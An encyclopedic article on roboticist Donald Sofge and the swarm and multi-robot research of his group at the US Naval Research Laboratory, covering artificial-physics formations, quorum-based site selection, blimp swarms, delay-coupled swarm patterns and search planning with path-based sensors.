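# Donald Sofge and Swarm Robotics Research at the US Naval Research Laboratory

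## Who is Donald Sofge, and what was the Distributed Autonomous Systems Group?

The Distributed Autonomous Systems Group at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington, D.C., studied how large groups of robots can work together without a person or central computer steering each one. Donald Sofge, the computer scientist and roboticist who led the group, joined the laboratory in 2001 and has since retired. In his curriculum vitae from about 2020, hosted by the University of Maryland, Sofge lists his main subjects as the control of robot teams and swarms, swarm intelligence, designs borrowed from animals, machine learning, and ways to verify that autonomous machines behave as intended.

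A navy can use such robots in places where it would rather not send people. One project on Sofge's list, from 2010, dealt with swarms of sensors for finding landmines. Another, which began in 2020, concerned planning paths through "lethally hostile environments with severely limited communication". Many cheap robots can work better there than one expensive machine, because the mission survives the loss of a few. *Bayesian Networks for Path-Based Sensors* (Srivastava, Kontoudis and colleagues, 2026), which Sofge co-wrote, describes how to work out where the dangers are by tracking which robots fail to come back.

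Radio is the other difficulty. Deep water and underground passages cut robots off from their base, and an enemy can jam the link. Zhou and Hunt (2026) point out in *Facultative Swarming* that even when the link works, an enemy who only listens can detect the signals between robots and their operator, locate their source and sometimes identify the type of controller. Robots that need little or no radio contact avoid much of this difficulty.

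### Central and decentralised control

Under central control, one planner collects data from all the robots, works out a joint plan and sends each robot its instructions. Warehouses that pack online orders are a common example, with a single planner routing hundreds of mobile robots between the shelves. The routes can be close to the best possible as long as the network stays up and the computer is fast enough.

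When something blocks an aisle, the planner has to find new collision-free paths for every robot in the jam, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Zhou and Hunt's solution is to have each robot in that aisle head for its own goal and keep its distance from whatever is close by, until the jam clears and the planner takes over again. In the meantime the aisle is under decentralised control, meaning each robot decides for itself, using what it senses nearby or receives from its neighbours.

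A swarm consists of many robots that each follow their own local rules, with no central controller dictating what they do together. Emergent behaviour is a pattern of the whole group that arises from the rules its members follow. For example, a flock of birds can hold its shape in flight without any bird needing a plan of the flock.

A robot team is smaller than a swarm, and its members coordinate on assigned tasks. Teams often combine different kinds of robots, and engineers call such teams heterogeneous. For example, a drone might search from above while a ground vehicle carries the equipment. A team may have a central planner, or its members may divide the work among themselves. In practice, the distinction between swarms and teams is loose, and Sofge described his research as covering both.

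The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory argues in the 2006 entry on swarm control in *A Timeline of NRL's Autonomous Systems Research* that swarms cope with uncertainty and change, organise themselves, and are less vulnerable because they have no centre. But local rules rarely produce the best overall plan, and engineers find it hard to prove in advance what pattern will emerge. Industrial users want both the best plan and that proof. A swarm designed to work without a network also can't use one when it is available, and Zhou and Hunt argue that many deployments have a good connection most of the time.

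They therefore propose robots that start under a central planner and fall back on swarm rules only under stress. In their simulation, a controller could choose among an optimal planner, a faster approximate planner and purely local rules. As the number of robots grew, the optimal planner was the first to run out of time. The controller dropped it once it finished fewer than 80 per cent of its batches of tasks within the time limit, and switched to local rules once the approximate planner fell below 50 per cent. Zhou and Hunt took the running times from benchmark runs, and the only stress they simulated was an overloaded planner. The switch under jamming, probably the case of most interest to a navy, has yet to be demonstrated. Much of the work by Sofge and his co-authors assumes the harder case, in which the connection is poor or absent throughout.

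### Sofge's career

Sofge earned a bachelor's degree in mathematical science from the University of North Florida in 1986 and a master's in electrical engineering from the University of Florida in 1988. He then spent thirteen years in industry, at first working on neural networks for control. These programs can learn from examples how a machine responds and adjust its settings accordingly. He began at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, where he worked on the manufacture of composite materials. From 1991 to 1999 he was a senior researcher and vice-president of engineering at the firm NeuroDyne, and for the first two of those years he was also a visiting scientist at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. His projects in the 1990s included work on fuel economy, damage detection in composites, and plasma etching of semiconductors, the last funded by Texas Instruments. He and David White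 edited the *Handbook of Intelligent Control*, published in 1992.

In 2000 and 2001, before he worked for the Navy, Sofge led a Navy-funded project on a robotic arm for manufacturing, his first Navy contract on the list. He was director of control system development at GreyPilgrim at the time, and he published on the arm's use in shipyards.

Sofge joined NRL in July 2001, and his project list after that date shows a move towards groups of robots. The earliest project listed from those years is "Coordinated Teams of Autonomous Systems", which ran from 2002 to 2006. Swarms first appear in a project title in 2008, for a study of sensor swarms under human direction. Later swarm projects covered landmine detection in 2010, group decisions in 2011 and pattern formation in 2018. From 2014 to 2016 he led MANTISS, a project on robot teams for search and surveillance.

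Around 2020 Sofge counted more than 160 refereed publications and 48 funded projects, 33 of them from his time at NRL. By February 2025 he had more than 200 publications, including 12 books, according to his biography in Schuler, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. These totals are a rough guide to his own output because his publication list includes prefaces and guest editorials as well as research papers, most entries have several authors, and the books on the 2020 list are edited collections, several of them about trust and autonomy.

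He also taught a graduate course on robot learning at the University of Maryland from 2016, and in autumn 2020 he began to co-teach one on the engineering of autonomous systems. He advised NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and other US bodies, and he was a technical adviser to the Defense Science Board's 2015 summer study on autonomy. He represented the United States on technical panels on autonomy at NATO and at TTCP, a defence research partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

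### The group, the centre and the building

Sofge's group belonged to the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence. Papers and biographies also link it to the similarly named Laboratory for Autonomous Systems Research, which is a building. His CV names the laboratory in the heading and the centre in the text below it.

NRL created the centre (NCARAI) in 1981. It is one of six branches of NRL's Information Technology Division, according to the laboratory's *Information Technology* page. Swarm research was a small part of its work, which also covers language, vision, human reasoning and how people work with machines.

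NRL finished the LASR building three decades later, in January 2012, and opened it that March. It has 50,000 square feet of floor space and cost $18 million, according to AFCEA's 2012 report *Navy Lab Bridges the Research Bench and the Fleet*. LASR then had only four permanent staff besides its director, Alan Schultz. Researchers from NRL's other divisions proposed projects and, once these were approved, moved in with their equipment for anything from a day to two years. Schultz also directed NCARAI, which partly explains why the two names so often appear together.

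LASR lets researchers test robots in rough conditions without the cost of a field trial. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *LASR Facilities* page describes a pool with a wave generator, a sand pit beside artificial cliffs, and a greenhouse that imitates a South-East Asian rainforest, with up to six inches of rain an hour. The largest hall measures 150 by 75 feet and is 30 feet high. Four glass-walled rooms overlook it, and researchers can use them to run trials or study how people handle the robots.

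For work on swarms, the most useful equipment in that hall is probably the motion-capture system. Its cameras track up to 50 objects at once, at least 120 times a second, and locate each to a tenth of a millimetre. Researchers can therefore compare a robot's estimate of its position with its actual position. They can also feed the camera positions back to the robots as part of the control loop. The robots then still make their own decisions, but they depend on a central service that they would not have at sea. The 50-object limit also constrains the size of swarm the system can track. In 2019 Sofge's team flew 30 miniature blimps together and hoped to fly more than 100 within the year, as Eichner (2019) reported in *Insect behavior, miniature blimps may unlock the key to military swarming technology*.

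### Funders and partners

The Navy funded most of the 33 projects that Sofge lists from his NRL years up to about 2020. NRL itself paid for 19, one of them explicitly from its base funds, and the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which sponsors science for the Navy, paid for nine. The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported two, DARPA one and the US Naval Academy one. The remaining project has no sponsor listed.

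Sofge's two main funders were ONR and NRL, and ONR appears to have been the chief backer of the swarm research he led. He was principal investigator, the scientist in charge, on seven of the nine ONR projects, and nearly all nine concerned teams or swarms. He lists himself as principal investigator on only two of the 19 projects that NRL funded. Many of those were on other subjects, such as robotic touch, very small aircraft and sensing modelled on bats, and he was a co-investigator on most of them.

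The University of Maryland had the closest ties to the group of any university. Sofge taught there, and Michael Otte, now on its staff, wrote a series of papers with him on search and task allocation. Georgia Tech hosted a talk by Sofge on pattern formation in swarms, and its researchers collaborated on the blimp work. Georgiy Kiselev, second author on the February 2025 balloon paper, was an undergraduate at the University of California, Davis, who came to NRL as an intern.

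### Retirement and the present state of the group

That balloon paper is also the latest known to describe Sofge as head of the group, by then called the Distributed Autonomous Systems Section. It concerns a single balloon with no engine, which must climb or sink to find a wind blowing the right way. Schuler and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated flights to choose, minute by minute, between rising, sinking and staying level. They then tested it on 5,000 simulated flights for each of four months of 2023. The balloon spent 51 per cent of its time within 50 kilometres of its target in July, but only 20 per cent in January. In their conclusion, they report a success rate of about 50 per cent, which matches only the best month. They had not yet tried the trained network on a real balloon.

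*Distributed Area Coverage with High Altitude Balloons Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haroon and Schuler, October 2025) extended the work from one balloon to several that divide an area among themselves. Tristan Schuler's biography in the paper still lists him in the Distributed Autonomous Systems Section.

Sofge had left the laboratory by May 2026, when Srivastava and colleagues listed his affiliations as "U.S. Naval Research Lab (Retired)" and the University of Maryland. If the February 2025 biography was up to date, he retired in the fifteen months between the two papers. The University of Maryland's *Sofge, Donald* page and the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Don Sofge* page still list him as the group's leader, with career details that date from around 2020.

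Public sources appear to name no successor, and it is unclear whether the group still exists under its old name. In August 2026, the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI)* page listed the Adaptive Systems, Intelligent Systems, Interactive Systems and Perceptual Systems sections, but not Sofge's. This is weak evidence that NRL has closed it, since the page gave the four sections as examples and still included the control of distributed unmanned vehicles among the centre's subjects.

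## How can a swarm move and decide without a central controller?

NRL's research on swarms began in the 1990s with physicomimetics, a method in which robots move as if they were particles under forces that exist only in software. Each robot measures where its neighbours are, calculates the push or pull that each would exert on it, and moves accordingly. William Spears and Diana Gordon introduced the idea in 1999, when both worked at the laboratory's AI centre. In *Using Artificial Physics to Control Agents*, they imagined a plane dropping a canister of very small aircraft, which would spread out into a regular grid that could work as one large radar antenna.

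### Artificial forces

The designer first sorts the objects in the robots' world into particle types, such as robots and obstacles, and then writes a force law for each pair of types. The simplest case has one type and one law. In the version that Spears, Spears and colleagues (2004), in *Distributed, Physics-Based Control of Swarms of Vehicles*, describe, the force between two robots a distance r apart has the strength

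F = G × m₁ × m₂ / rᵖ

The masses m₁ and m₂ are normally 1. G sets the strength of the force, and p, normally 2, sets how quickly it fades with distance. The designer picks a spacing, R. Robots closer together than R repel each other, robots between R and 1.5R apart attract each other, and beyond 1.5R there is no force.

With the paper's standard settings (G = 1,200 and R = 50), two robots 40 units apart push each other away with a force of 1,200/40² = 0.75. At 60 units they pull together with a force of 0.33. A cap of 1 limits the force at short range. Each robot adds the forces from all its neighbours, changes its velocity in proportion, loses some speed to artificial friction, moves for one time step and measures again.

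Neighbours therefore tend to settle a distance R apart. Six robots fit exactly around a seventh at that spacing, so the robots form a lattice of hexagons, although none of them has any information about that shape. The next-nearest robots in such a lattice are 1.73R away, so the cut-off at 1.5R prevents their pull from distorting it.

Spears and colleagues started 200 simulated robots in a tight cluster and let them move for 1,000 steps. They measured how far the lines of the resulting lattice deviated from a common direction. Random placement gives an average error of 15 degrees, while the swarm averaged 5.6 degrees across 40 runs. The example lattice they show has a flaw near the centre and a ragged edge. Each point of the lattice held about 2.5 robots on average, which Spears and Gordon had not expected. They counted this as an advantage because the lattice keeps its shape if one of several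 robots at a point fails.

The clusters also show why emergent behaviour is hard to predict. The researchers expected the clusters to shrink steadily as they slowly lowered G. Instead the clusters hardly changed until G reached 700, then broke up completely by 600, much as a solid melts. A designer who tunes such a swarm in small steps could see its behaviour change suddenly.

The simulated robots had no physical size and could not collide, so a real swarm needs separate software to avoid collisions. Spears and colleagues also ran the method on seven real robots, which could stop and turn on the spot. Sofge was working with Spears on swarm design by 2006, according to his publication list, hosted by the University of Maryland, and he later used physics-inspired motion to search for targets.

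### Vehicles that cannot move in every direction

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop or slide sideways, and a car-like robot has to drive to turn. Apker and Potter (2012) point out in *Robotic Swarms as Solids, Liquids and Gasses* that such vehicles therefore could not do everything the early simulations showed. In 2011, Apker, Potter, Jamie Lennon and Sofge had proposed a remedy called the dumbbell agent.

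It replaces the single particle with two, one in front of the point about which the vehicle turns and one behind it. The forces on the two particles set the vehicle's speed, and a sideways force on either particle also turns the vehicle. The software can add a separate turning force, for example to keep a camera pointed at a landmark. It also limits commands to speeds and turns the vehicle can manage.

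In simulation, formations of five or more such vehicles could follow a target only at speeds below 2 per cent of one vehicle's top speed. When each vehicle also matched its heading to its neighbours', the group could move at full speed.

Apker and Potter treat a tight formation as a "solid" and add two other modes. In the liquid mode, which suits travel, an obstacle pushes a robot sideways around it instead of straight back, so the swarm flows past. In the gas mode, which is for aircraft that have to keep moving, each aircraft flies at a constant speed and turns harder the further its heading is from the target. Simulated aircraft followed one another in a spiral over the target when this steering response was weak, and scattered over a wider area when it was strong. An operator can therefore choose between more time over the target and wider coverage.

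Robots that follow forces can also get stuck where the pull of a goal and the push of a wall cancel out. In *Overcoming Local Minima Through Viscoelastic Fluid-Inspired Swarm Behavior*, McGuire changed the forces on each robot to weaken such traps, and tested the method in simulation and on real blimps. The method often removed the trap altogether. A central planner can guarantee finding a route if one exists. McGuire, Schuler, Sofge and colleagues weigh this advantage against the planner's heavy demands on computing and radio.

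### Choosing a site by quorum

Artificial forces can hold a formation together but are less helpful when a swarm must choose between several destinations. Sofge addressed this with quorum sensing, in which members commit to an option once enough neighbours favour it.

Bacteria coordinate without a central controller by constantly releasing signalling molecules. Once the concentration passes a threshold, the whole colony changes its behaviour. The ant *Temnothorax albipennis* also takes the quality of the options into account when choosing a nest. A scout that finds a possible nest returns home and waits before leading another ant there. The better the site, the shorter the wait, so good sites fill up faster. When the ants at one site meet each other often enough, they start to move the colony, so no central count is needed.

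In 2011, Sofge and Lawless turned this into a procedure for robots in *Quorum Sensing for Collective Action and Decision-Making in Mobile Autonomous Teams*. The robots search in parallel, and each judges what it finds and shares its judgement with nearby robots. Any robot can trigger the group's decision once it senses a quorum. Sofge and Lawless applied the procedure to a field of buried landmines, where robots with different sensors, such as metal detectors or ground-penetrating radar, had to collaborate to identify a mine. Because each robot deals only with its surroundings, adding robots does not overload a shared radio channel.

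A swarm that waits for more evidence usually chooses better but takes longer. Cai and Sofge (2019), in *An Urgency Dependent Quorum Sensing Algorithm for N-Site Selection in Autonomous Swarms*, made this trade-off adjustable with an urgency setting, u, from 0 to 10. The robots start in a "nest", and u/10 is the share of undecided robots that go out to explore. A robot that finds a site of quality v (between 0 and 1) begins to favour it with probability

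½ × (u/10 + v)

give or take some sensor error. For a middling site with v = 0.6, the probability is 40 per cent at an urgency of 2 and 70 per cent at an urgency of 8, so a hurried swarm is easier to please. Urgency also affects what happens next. When it is high, most robots that favour a site stay there, and a quorum builds up quickly. When it is low, more of them return to the nest and exchange reports. A robot that hears of a better site visits it, and switches only if its own measurement agrees.

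Cai and Sofge simulated choices among two, three and four sites in an arena 4.5 metres square. The best accuracy was 99.98 per cent and the fastest decision took 4.4 minutes, but these results are from opposite ends of a trade-off between accuracy and speed. The paper does not give the accuracy of the fastest decisions. At high urgency the swarm sometimes split between sites because too few robots were exchanging reports, which may well be worse than a poor choice for a group that has to stay together.

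In most earlier methods, robots permanently discard the sites they reject, which is a problem if the chosen site later deteriorates. *Quorum Sensing Re-evaluation Algorithm for N-Site Selection in Autonomous Swarms* (Khurana and Sofge, 2020) presents a method in which robots remember rejected sites. If the chosen site loses value and another is now better, the robots become undecided and compare the sites again. The paper's example is a shelter that becomes unsafe after a hurricane.

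Khurana and Sofge tested this with 50 simulated robots and a quorum of five. In some runs the value of the chosen site stayed the same, and in others the program lowered it as soon as the robots sensed a quorum there. They ran 100 trials per setting and recorded how many robots ended up at a good site. Only the better site counted as good when there were two, but either of the best two counted when there were three or more, so the last column below gives the score robots would get by choosing at random.

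| Sites | Without re-evaluation | With re-evaluation | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 80.7% | 93.9% | 67% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 89.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 93.8% | 40% |

The gain for two sites could easily be due to chance, but the other three gains are statistically significant. Re-evaluation added roughly 100 milliseconds to the average decision in the simulation, but this is a poor guide to how long real robots would need to travel back and look again. Khurana and Sofge rated sites only by their distance from the nest and allowed one change of decision. Their proposed next step is to test with real drones.

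### The blimp swarm

Sofge's group used miniature blimps from Georgia Tech for experiments with real robots. Lin, Zhang and colleagues explain that blimps stay up for a long time, and that their soft envelopes survive bumps and are unlikely to hurt anyone. Researchers can therefore fly many of them indoors at once. The group flew 30 blimps in December 2018, according to Naval News' *SAS 2019* (2019). Each blimp ran its own program and responded to the others in flight.

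The group's next target was more than 100 blimps by the end of 2019, but it never publicly reported reaching that number. In August of that year, the caption to a Navy video, *Blimp Swarm Research* (Snyder 2019), still listed it as a goal, and the group's 2019 conference paper on the blimps has "25+" in its title. Sofge also told Eichner that he hoped to design behaviours for as many as 10,000 machines. Building them would be only part of the difficulty, because robots in a swarm constantly move in and out of radio range, which makes it hard to design even a network that connects them.

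Collisions are another problem of scale. In a talk abstract in Georgia Tech's *DCL Seminar Series* (2018), Sofge described experiments on blimps that hold a pattern through simple communication rules. Although the blimps have soft envelopes, every collision counted as fatal, and the robots involved were removed. Repulsion between the robots can reduce these losses, but Sofge's team found that it also changes how the swarm moves. A designer therefore can't work out the pattern first and add collision avoidance afterwards.

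In a later test, described in *Wall Climbing Emergent Behavior in a Swarm of Real-World Miniature Autonomous Blimps* (2023), Schuler, Kabacinski and colleagues ordered a swarm of blimps to the other side of a wall without giving it any information about the wall. Each blimp controlled its height with a downward-facing ultrasonic sensor, and the climbing arose from the blimps' responses to what they sensed. But they still relied on motion-capture cameras in the room for their horizontal position. The group also worked on ways for people to direct blimps by gesture.

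### When messages arrive late

Radio messages arrive with a delay, so a robot that steers by them reacts to its neighbours' earlier positions. Ira Schwartz and other NRL physicists had predicted that such delays can switch a swarm from one pattern of movement to another. Edwards, deZonia and colleagues at NRL and the University of Pennsylvania tested the prediction with drones and small boats in *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments* (2020). Sofge did not co-write this paper, but he did co-write a related workshop paper in 2019.

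In their model, every robot i follows the same equation of motion:

acceleration = β(v₀² − vᵢ²)**v**ᵢ − (α/N) Σⱼ [**r**ᵢ(t) − **r**ⱼ(t − τ)] + repulsion

The first term speeds the robot up when its speed vᵢ is below the preferred speed v₀ and slows it down when it is above, and β sets the strength of this correction. The second term pulls the robot towards each of the other robots in a swarm of N, and the pull grows with distance, like that of a spring. The coupling α sets the strength of the pull, and the delay τ means that the robot is pulled towards where the others were τ seconds ago. The last term keeps robots from colliding and uses their current positions.

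With a short delay the swarm *translates*, meaning that all the robots travel in a straight line in the same direction. The places they are pulled towards lie behind them, so a longer delay slows them down. Szwaykowska, Schwartz and colleagues calculated in *Collective motion patterns of swarms with delay coupling* (2016) how the swarm slows as coupling and delay increase, until it can no longer travel. The robots then form a *ring* and circle a fixed centre, some clockwise and some anticlockwise. If the coupling is strong and the delay is longer still, they bunch together and circle as one cluster, which is the *rotating* pattern.

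Basic physics gives the size of the ring. The robots are spread around the centre, so their past positions also average out to the centre, and the delay does not affect the result. Each robot is pulled towards the centre with an acceleration of αr, where α is the coupling and r is the robot's distance from the centre. Staying on a circle at speed v₀ requires an acceleration of v₀²/r. Setting the two equal gives a radius of v₀/√α and a period of 2π/√α. With a coupling of 0.09 and a speed of 0.2 metres per second, the radius should be 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67 metres and one lap should take 2π/0.3 ≈ 20.9 seconds.

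Edwards and colleagues checked this in a mixed reality experiment, flying one real drone that interacted with 49 simulated ones. The swarm settled into a ring with an average radius of 0.68 metres and a period of 21.2 seconds.

The match looks worse for the rotating pattern, where the paper predicts a radius of 0.32 metres and a period of 6.55 seconds, but the measured values are 0.26 metres and 5.68 seconds. The gap probably comes from a calculation error rather than a failure of the theory, because the printed prediction seems to mix two systems of units. Putting the listed settings directly into the equation of motion gives about 0.26 metres and 5.6 seconds.

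The close agreement is weaker evidence about real drones than it seems, because 49 of the 50 robots in each average were simulated with the same equation that produced the prediction. In the rotating pattern, the cluster has to move at about 0.29 metres per second, well above the preferred speed. The real drone's built-in safety limits kept it from accelerating quickly, so it lagged behind and never joined the cluster.

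In another flight the researchers kept the coupling at 1.5 and raised the delay by 0.3 seconds every ten seconds. The swarm went through all three patterns in the predicted order, changing from translating to a ring at a delay between 1.8 and 2.4 seconds, and from a ring to rotating at around 4 seconds. The 2016 calculation predicted that straight-line travel would become impossible at about 0.5 seconds. The change may have come later because the swarm had too little time to settle between steps. The swarm's history also matters. In three runs with a coupling of 1.0, the change from ring to rotating came at 3.5, 4.0 and 4.8 seconds, depending on how the swarm had started and how quickly the delay rose, so an operator who knew only the current delay could not be sure which pattern to expect.

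The boat experiments relied more on real machines. Three boats, each 12 centimetres long, shared a tank with 12 simulated ones, and all 15 used collision avoidance. The boats still formed the patterns and switched between them, with delays of 10 seconds for the ring and 35 or more for the rotating pattern. The rings were less tidy because boats that had just avoided a collision were slow to pick up speed and sometimes cut through the middle. Edwards and colleagues also mention successful ring experiments with eight real miniature drones and 16 simulated ones.

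All of these swarms relied on a central computer. Cameras tracked the real robots, and a simulator on a ground station held every position, worked out the commands and sent them to the robots. The simulator created the delay by using old positions from a stored list. One of the paper's arguments for mixed reality is that real radio is very hard to simulate, yet the delays came from the simulator and were the same for every pair of robots. The experiments show how vehicles move under a fixed delay, but they did not test how a swarm copes with real messages that arrive late, out of order or not at all.

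The model also assumes that every robot receives information from every other, which Edwards and colleagues call impractical for a fully real swarm. Earlier simulations by Szwaykowska and colleagues offer some reassurance, because the patterns persisted with fewer than half of the possible links in place and among robots that accelerated at different rates.

### Learned rules

In all these methods a person writes the rule for one robot and then sees what the group does. It is harder to start from a desired group behaviour and find a rule that produces it. In 2020 Sofge and his co-authors published two papers that used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. One was on cooperative swarming and the other on a swarm that chases an evader.

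Rajbhandari and Sofge (2023) tried artificial evolution instead in *Learning NEAT Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*. Their program starts with a population of candidate rules for the individual robot, scores them by how well the whole group performs, and breeds new candidates from the better ones. They tested it on simulated Georgia Tech blimps, but still described learning an individual rule for a desired group behaviour as a challenging problem. Haroon and Schuler returned to reinforcement learning in their balloon study of October 2025, the most recent work from Sofge's former section.

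## How do robot teams search and share out tasks when communication fails?

Sofge's main project on search was MANTISS (Mobile Autonomous Navy Teams for Information Search and Surveillance). It dealt with teams of different kinds of vehicles that go where they are likely to gather the most information. Sofge and his co-authors later applied the same principle to places from which robots cannot report.

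### Searching where there is most to learn

Engineers measure expected learning as mutual information, the amount by which an observation should, on average, reduce uncertainty about something unknown. For a yes-or-no question in which "yes" has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This uncertainty, measured in bits, is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose a drone's camera is right 90 per cent of the time, and the drone looks at a patch of ground with a 50 per cent chance of containing a survivor. Afterwards the probability is either 90 or 10 per cent, and the uncertainty has fallen by 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47. If the patch had only a 5 per cent chance of containing a survivor, the same look would reduce uncertainty by just 0.12 bits on average, because there is probably no survivor there anyway.

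A second look at the first patch adds just 0.21 bits. The value of each stretch of a route therefore depends on where the drone has already been, so shortest-path software, which adds up a fixed value for each stretch, can't plan such a search. Kuhlman worked on this problem in *Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Performing Information Gathering Tasks* (2018), partly funded by MANTISS. Kuhlman's planner for search-and-rescue drones extends many routes step by step and drops a route once even an optimistic estimate of its final value is too low. In simulation, its running time grew only in proportion to the number of cells on the map. Sydney, Paley and Sofge had already combined the search for information with physics-inspired motion in 2015 to detect targets with several drones.

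### What communication is worth

Robots that communicate can divide an area between them, while silent robots may search the same ground several times. Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2018), in *Competitive Target Search with Multi-Agent Teams*, put a number on this difference with a game in which two teams race to find a stationary target. If n silent robots compete against m robots that communicate, the silent team wins with probability

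P = 1 − m/(n + 1) × [1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁺¹]

Two teams of five robots have equal chances of winning if both communicate. If one team is silent, its chance drops to 39 per cent, and it would need eight robots to become the favourite. With two robots on each side, the silent team still has a 42 per cent chance, so communication matters more in larger teams.

The formula assumes an ideal search in which robots lose no time to turns or awkward starting positions, but Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge report that simulations and experiments agreed well with their analysis. The game also does not penalize radio use. An enemy can locate a transmitter from its signals, so a navy might well choose to use three extra robots to avoid transmitting.

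### A missing robot as a sensor

When robots can't communicate from the field, the findings of any robot that fails to return are lost. *Path Planning for Information Gathering with Lethal Hazards and No Communication* (2018), by Otte and Sofge, considers a search for survivors among hidden hazards. The robots can upload data only at fixed sites, such as a ship or a base. They can't report a hazard, because they detect one only when it destroys them. But the base has a record of each robot's planned route, so a failure to return is evidence of a hazard somewhere along that route.

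Otte and Sofge call this a path-based sensor, meaning an observation that shows whether an event happened somewhere along a route, but not where. The event need not be destructive. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an underwater robot that collects water in a tank as it travels. A laboratory can later find out whether the water contains a certain microorganism, but not where the robot picked it up.

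For a simple example, take a route through three cells, A, B and C. Each has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hazard, and a hazard always destroys the robot. The robot survives with probability 0.9³ = 72.9 per cent, in which case all three cells are safe. It fails to return with probability 27.1 per cent, and Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of a hazard in A:

P(hazard in A | loss) = P(loss | hazard in A) × P(hazard in A) / P(loss) = 1 × 0.1 / 0.271 ≈ 37%

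The result is the same for B and C. The three figures add up to more than 100 per cent because more than one cell may contain a hazard.

Otte and Sofge's method also allows for robots that break down on their own and for hazards that sometimes let a robot pass. Their program computes a separate map for each cell in which the robot could have been destroyed. If the robot was destroyed in B, for instance, then A is safe, B has a hazard and C still has a 10 per cent chance of one. The program then averages the maps, weighting each by the probability that the robot was destroyed in that cell. In the example the weights are 37 per cent for A, 33 for B and 30 for C, and the average again gives every cell a 37 per cent chance of a hazard.

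If a second robot then crosses only A and survives, whatever destroyed the first robot must be in B or C, so the probability for each should rise to 0.1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 53 per cent. The program can calculate this only if it has kept a record of the first robot's route. If it has stored just one probability per cell, it sets A to zero and leaves B and C at 37 per cent, because nothing in the map links the three cells.

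Otte and Sofge's method has this weakness. So does every later method that keeps only a map, including the one in the 2026 paper, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. The alternative is to save every result and consider how they interact, which soon becomes too much to compute. Even a grid of 15 by 15 cells has 2²²⁵ possible arrangements of hazards.

### Choosing the next route

The planner does the same calculation before the robot leaves. In the example, the total uncertainty about the three cells starts at 1.41 bits. It would fall to zero if the robot survived and rise to 2.85 bits if it did not. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.77 bits, so the trip would reduce the uncertainty by about 0.6 bits on average. For a single cell, a visit gives the most information about hazards when the chance of one is 50 per cent.

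Each possible route gets a score:

score = a × P(survival) × (information about targets) + b × (information about hazards)

The user chooses the weights a and b. Only the information about targets depends on the robot's survival, since the base gains information about hazards whether or not the robot returns. Routes must start and end at upload sites and stay within the robot's range. There are too many routes to check them all, so the planner works backwards from the destination and keeps only the best continuation it has found for each cell at each time step. The chosen route may therefore not be the best.

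Otte and Sofge tested the method in simulation on a 15-by-15 grid with 10 hazards and 20 targets. Each robot could make 25 moves and had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down on each move, so about 22 per cent of full-length trips would fail even without hazards. They compared their planner with random routes, with robots that always take the most informative next step, and with a planner that ignores hazards. Over 30 random layouts, their planner consistently did best on the quantity the user had chosen to maximise.

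Ignoring the hazards gave the worst results. When a robot fails to return, the map of targets stays the same, so a planner that uses only this map sends the next robot down the same route until one gets through.

In one run, hazards destroyed half of the robots that met them. After 300 trips, the map correctly showed all 10 hazards and 19 of the 20 targets. By then, the planner was sending robots into a cell with a known hazard to find out whether it also held a target. This makes sense only if robots cost almost nothing, as Otte and Sofge assumed, so the 2018 method is better suited to very cheap robots than to vehicles a navy would want to recover.

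### Losing fewer robots

Under the original method, a robot that has just found a survivor continues along its planned route, however dangerous the rest of it is. In *Enhancing Search and Rescue Capabilities in Hazardous Communication-Denied Environments through Path-Based Sensors*, Mendelsohn, Sofge and Otte (2024) let the robot turn back, but only by retracing its path. If robots could take any route home, a missing one might have met a hazard almost anywhere, so its loss would give the base much less information about where the hazards are.

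At each cell, the robot compares how much information it can expect to deliver by going on and by turning back. Suppose it has collected 4 bits about targets and could collect 1 more, with a 30 per cent risk of destruction ahead and a 5 per cent risk on the way back. Ignoring what the base would learn from the robot's loss, it can expect to deliver 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 bits by going on and 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 bits by turning back, so it turns back.

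The method reduced losses by 20 per cent in most of the simulated cases, and by as much as 40 per cent in some. On larger maps, the robots gathered information more slowly at first but caught up later. Mendelsohn and colleagues recommend the method for searches with roughly 100 to 200 trips or more, or when saving robots is a priority.

Survivors are often close to whatever trapped them, so Srivastava, Kontoudis and colleagues (2023), in *Path-Based Sensors*, gave the program an estimate of how likely a cell with a hazard is to also contain a target. They sent 100 simulated robots, one after another, into a 9-by-9 grid and tried six levels of lethality, the chance that a hazard destroys a robot that enters its cell. The estimate helped only at 50 and 60 per cent lethality. At higher levels the program reported targets in cells that contained only hazards, probably because missing robots deliver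 no camera readings, so the program must infer targets from suspected hazards alone.

The largest reported improvement came in May 2026, when Srivastava and colleagues changed the calculation made after a robot is lost. They replaced the average of separate maps with a Bayesian network, a model of which unknowns affect which others. The network combines the hazards, the place of destruction and the robot's failure to return in one calculation. They also used it with several robots at a time, each in its own region, with borders that give every region about the same uncertainty.

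The tests used a 15-by-15 grid with seven hazards and 15 trials per setting. The table shows the average number of robots lost before uncertainty fell to a tenth of its starting value.

| Robots sent per round | Older method, 70% lethality | Bayesian network, 70% lethality | Older method, 90% lethality | Bayesian network, 90% lethality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 1,000 | 60.1 | over 1,000 | 25.2 |
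| 3 | 464.9 | 54.7 | 478.3 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 294.1 | 71.7 | 287.9 | 40.3 |
| 7 | 261.2 | 86.6 | 245.6 | 51.2 |

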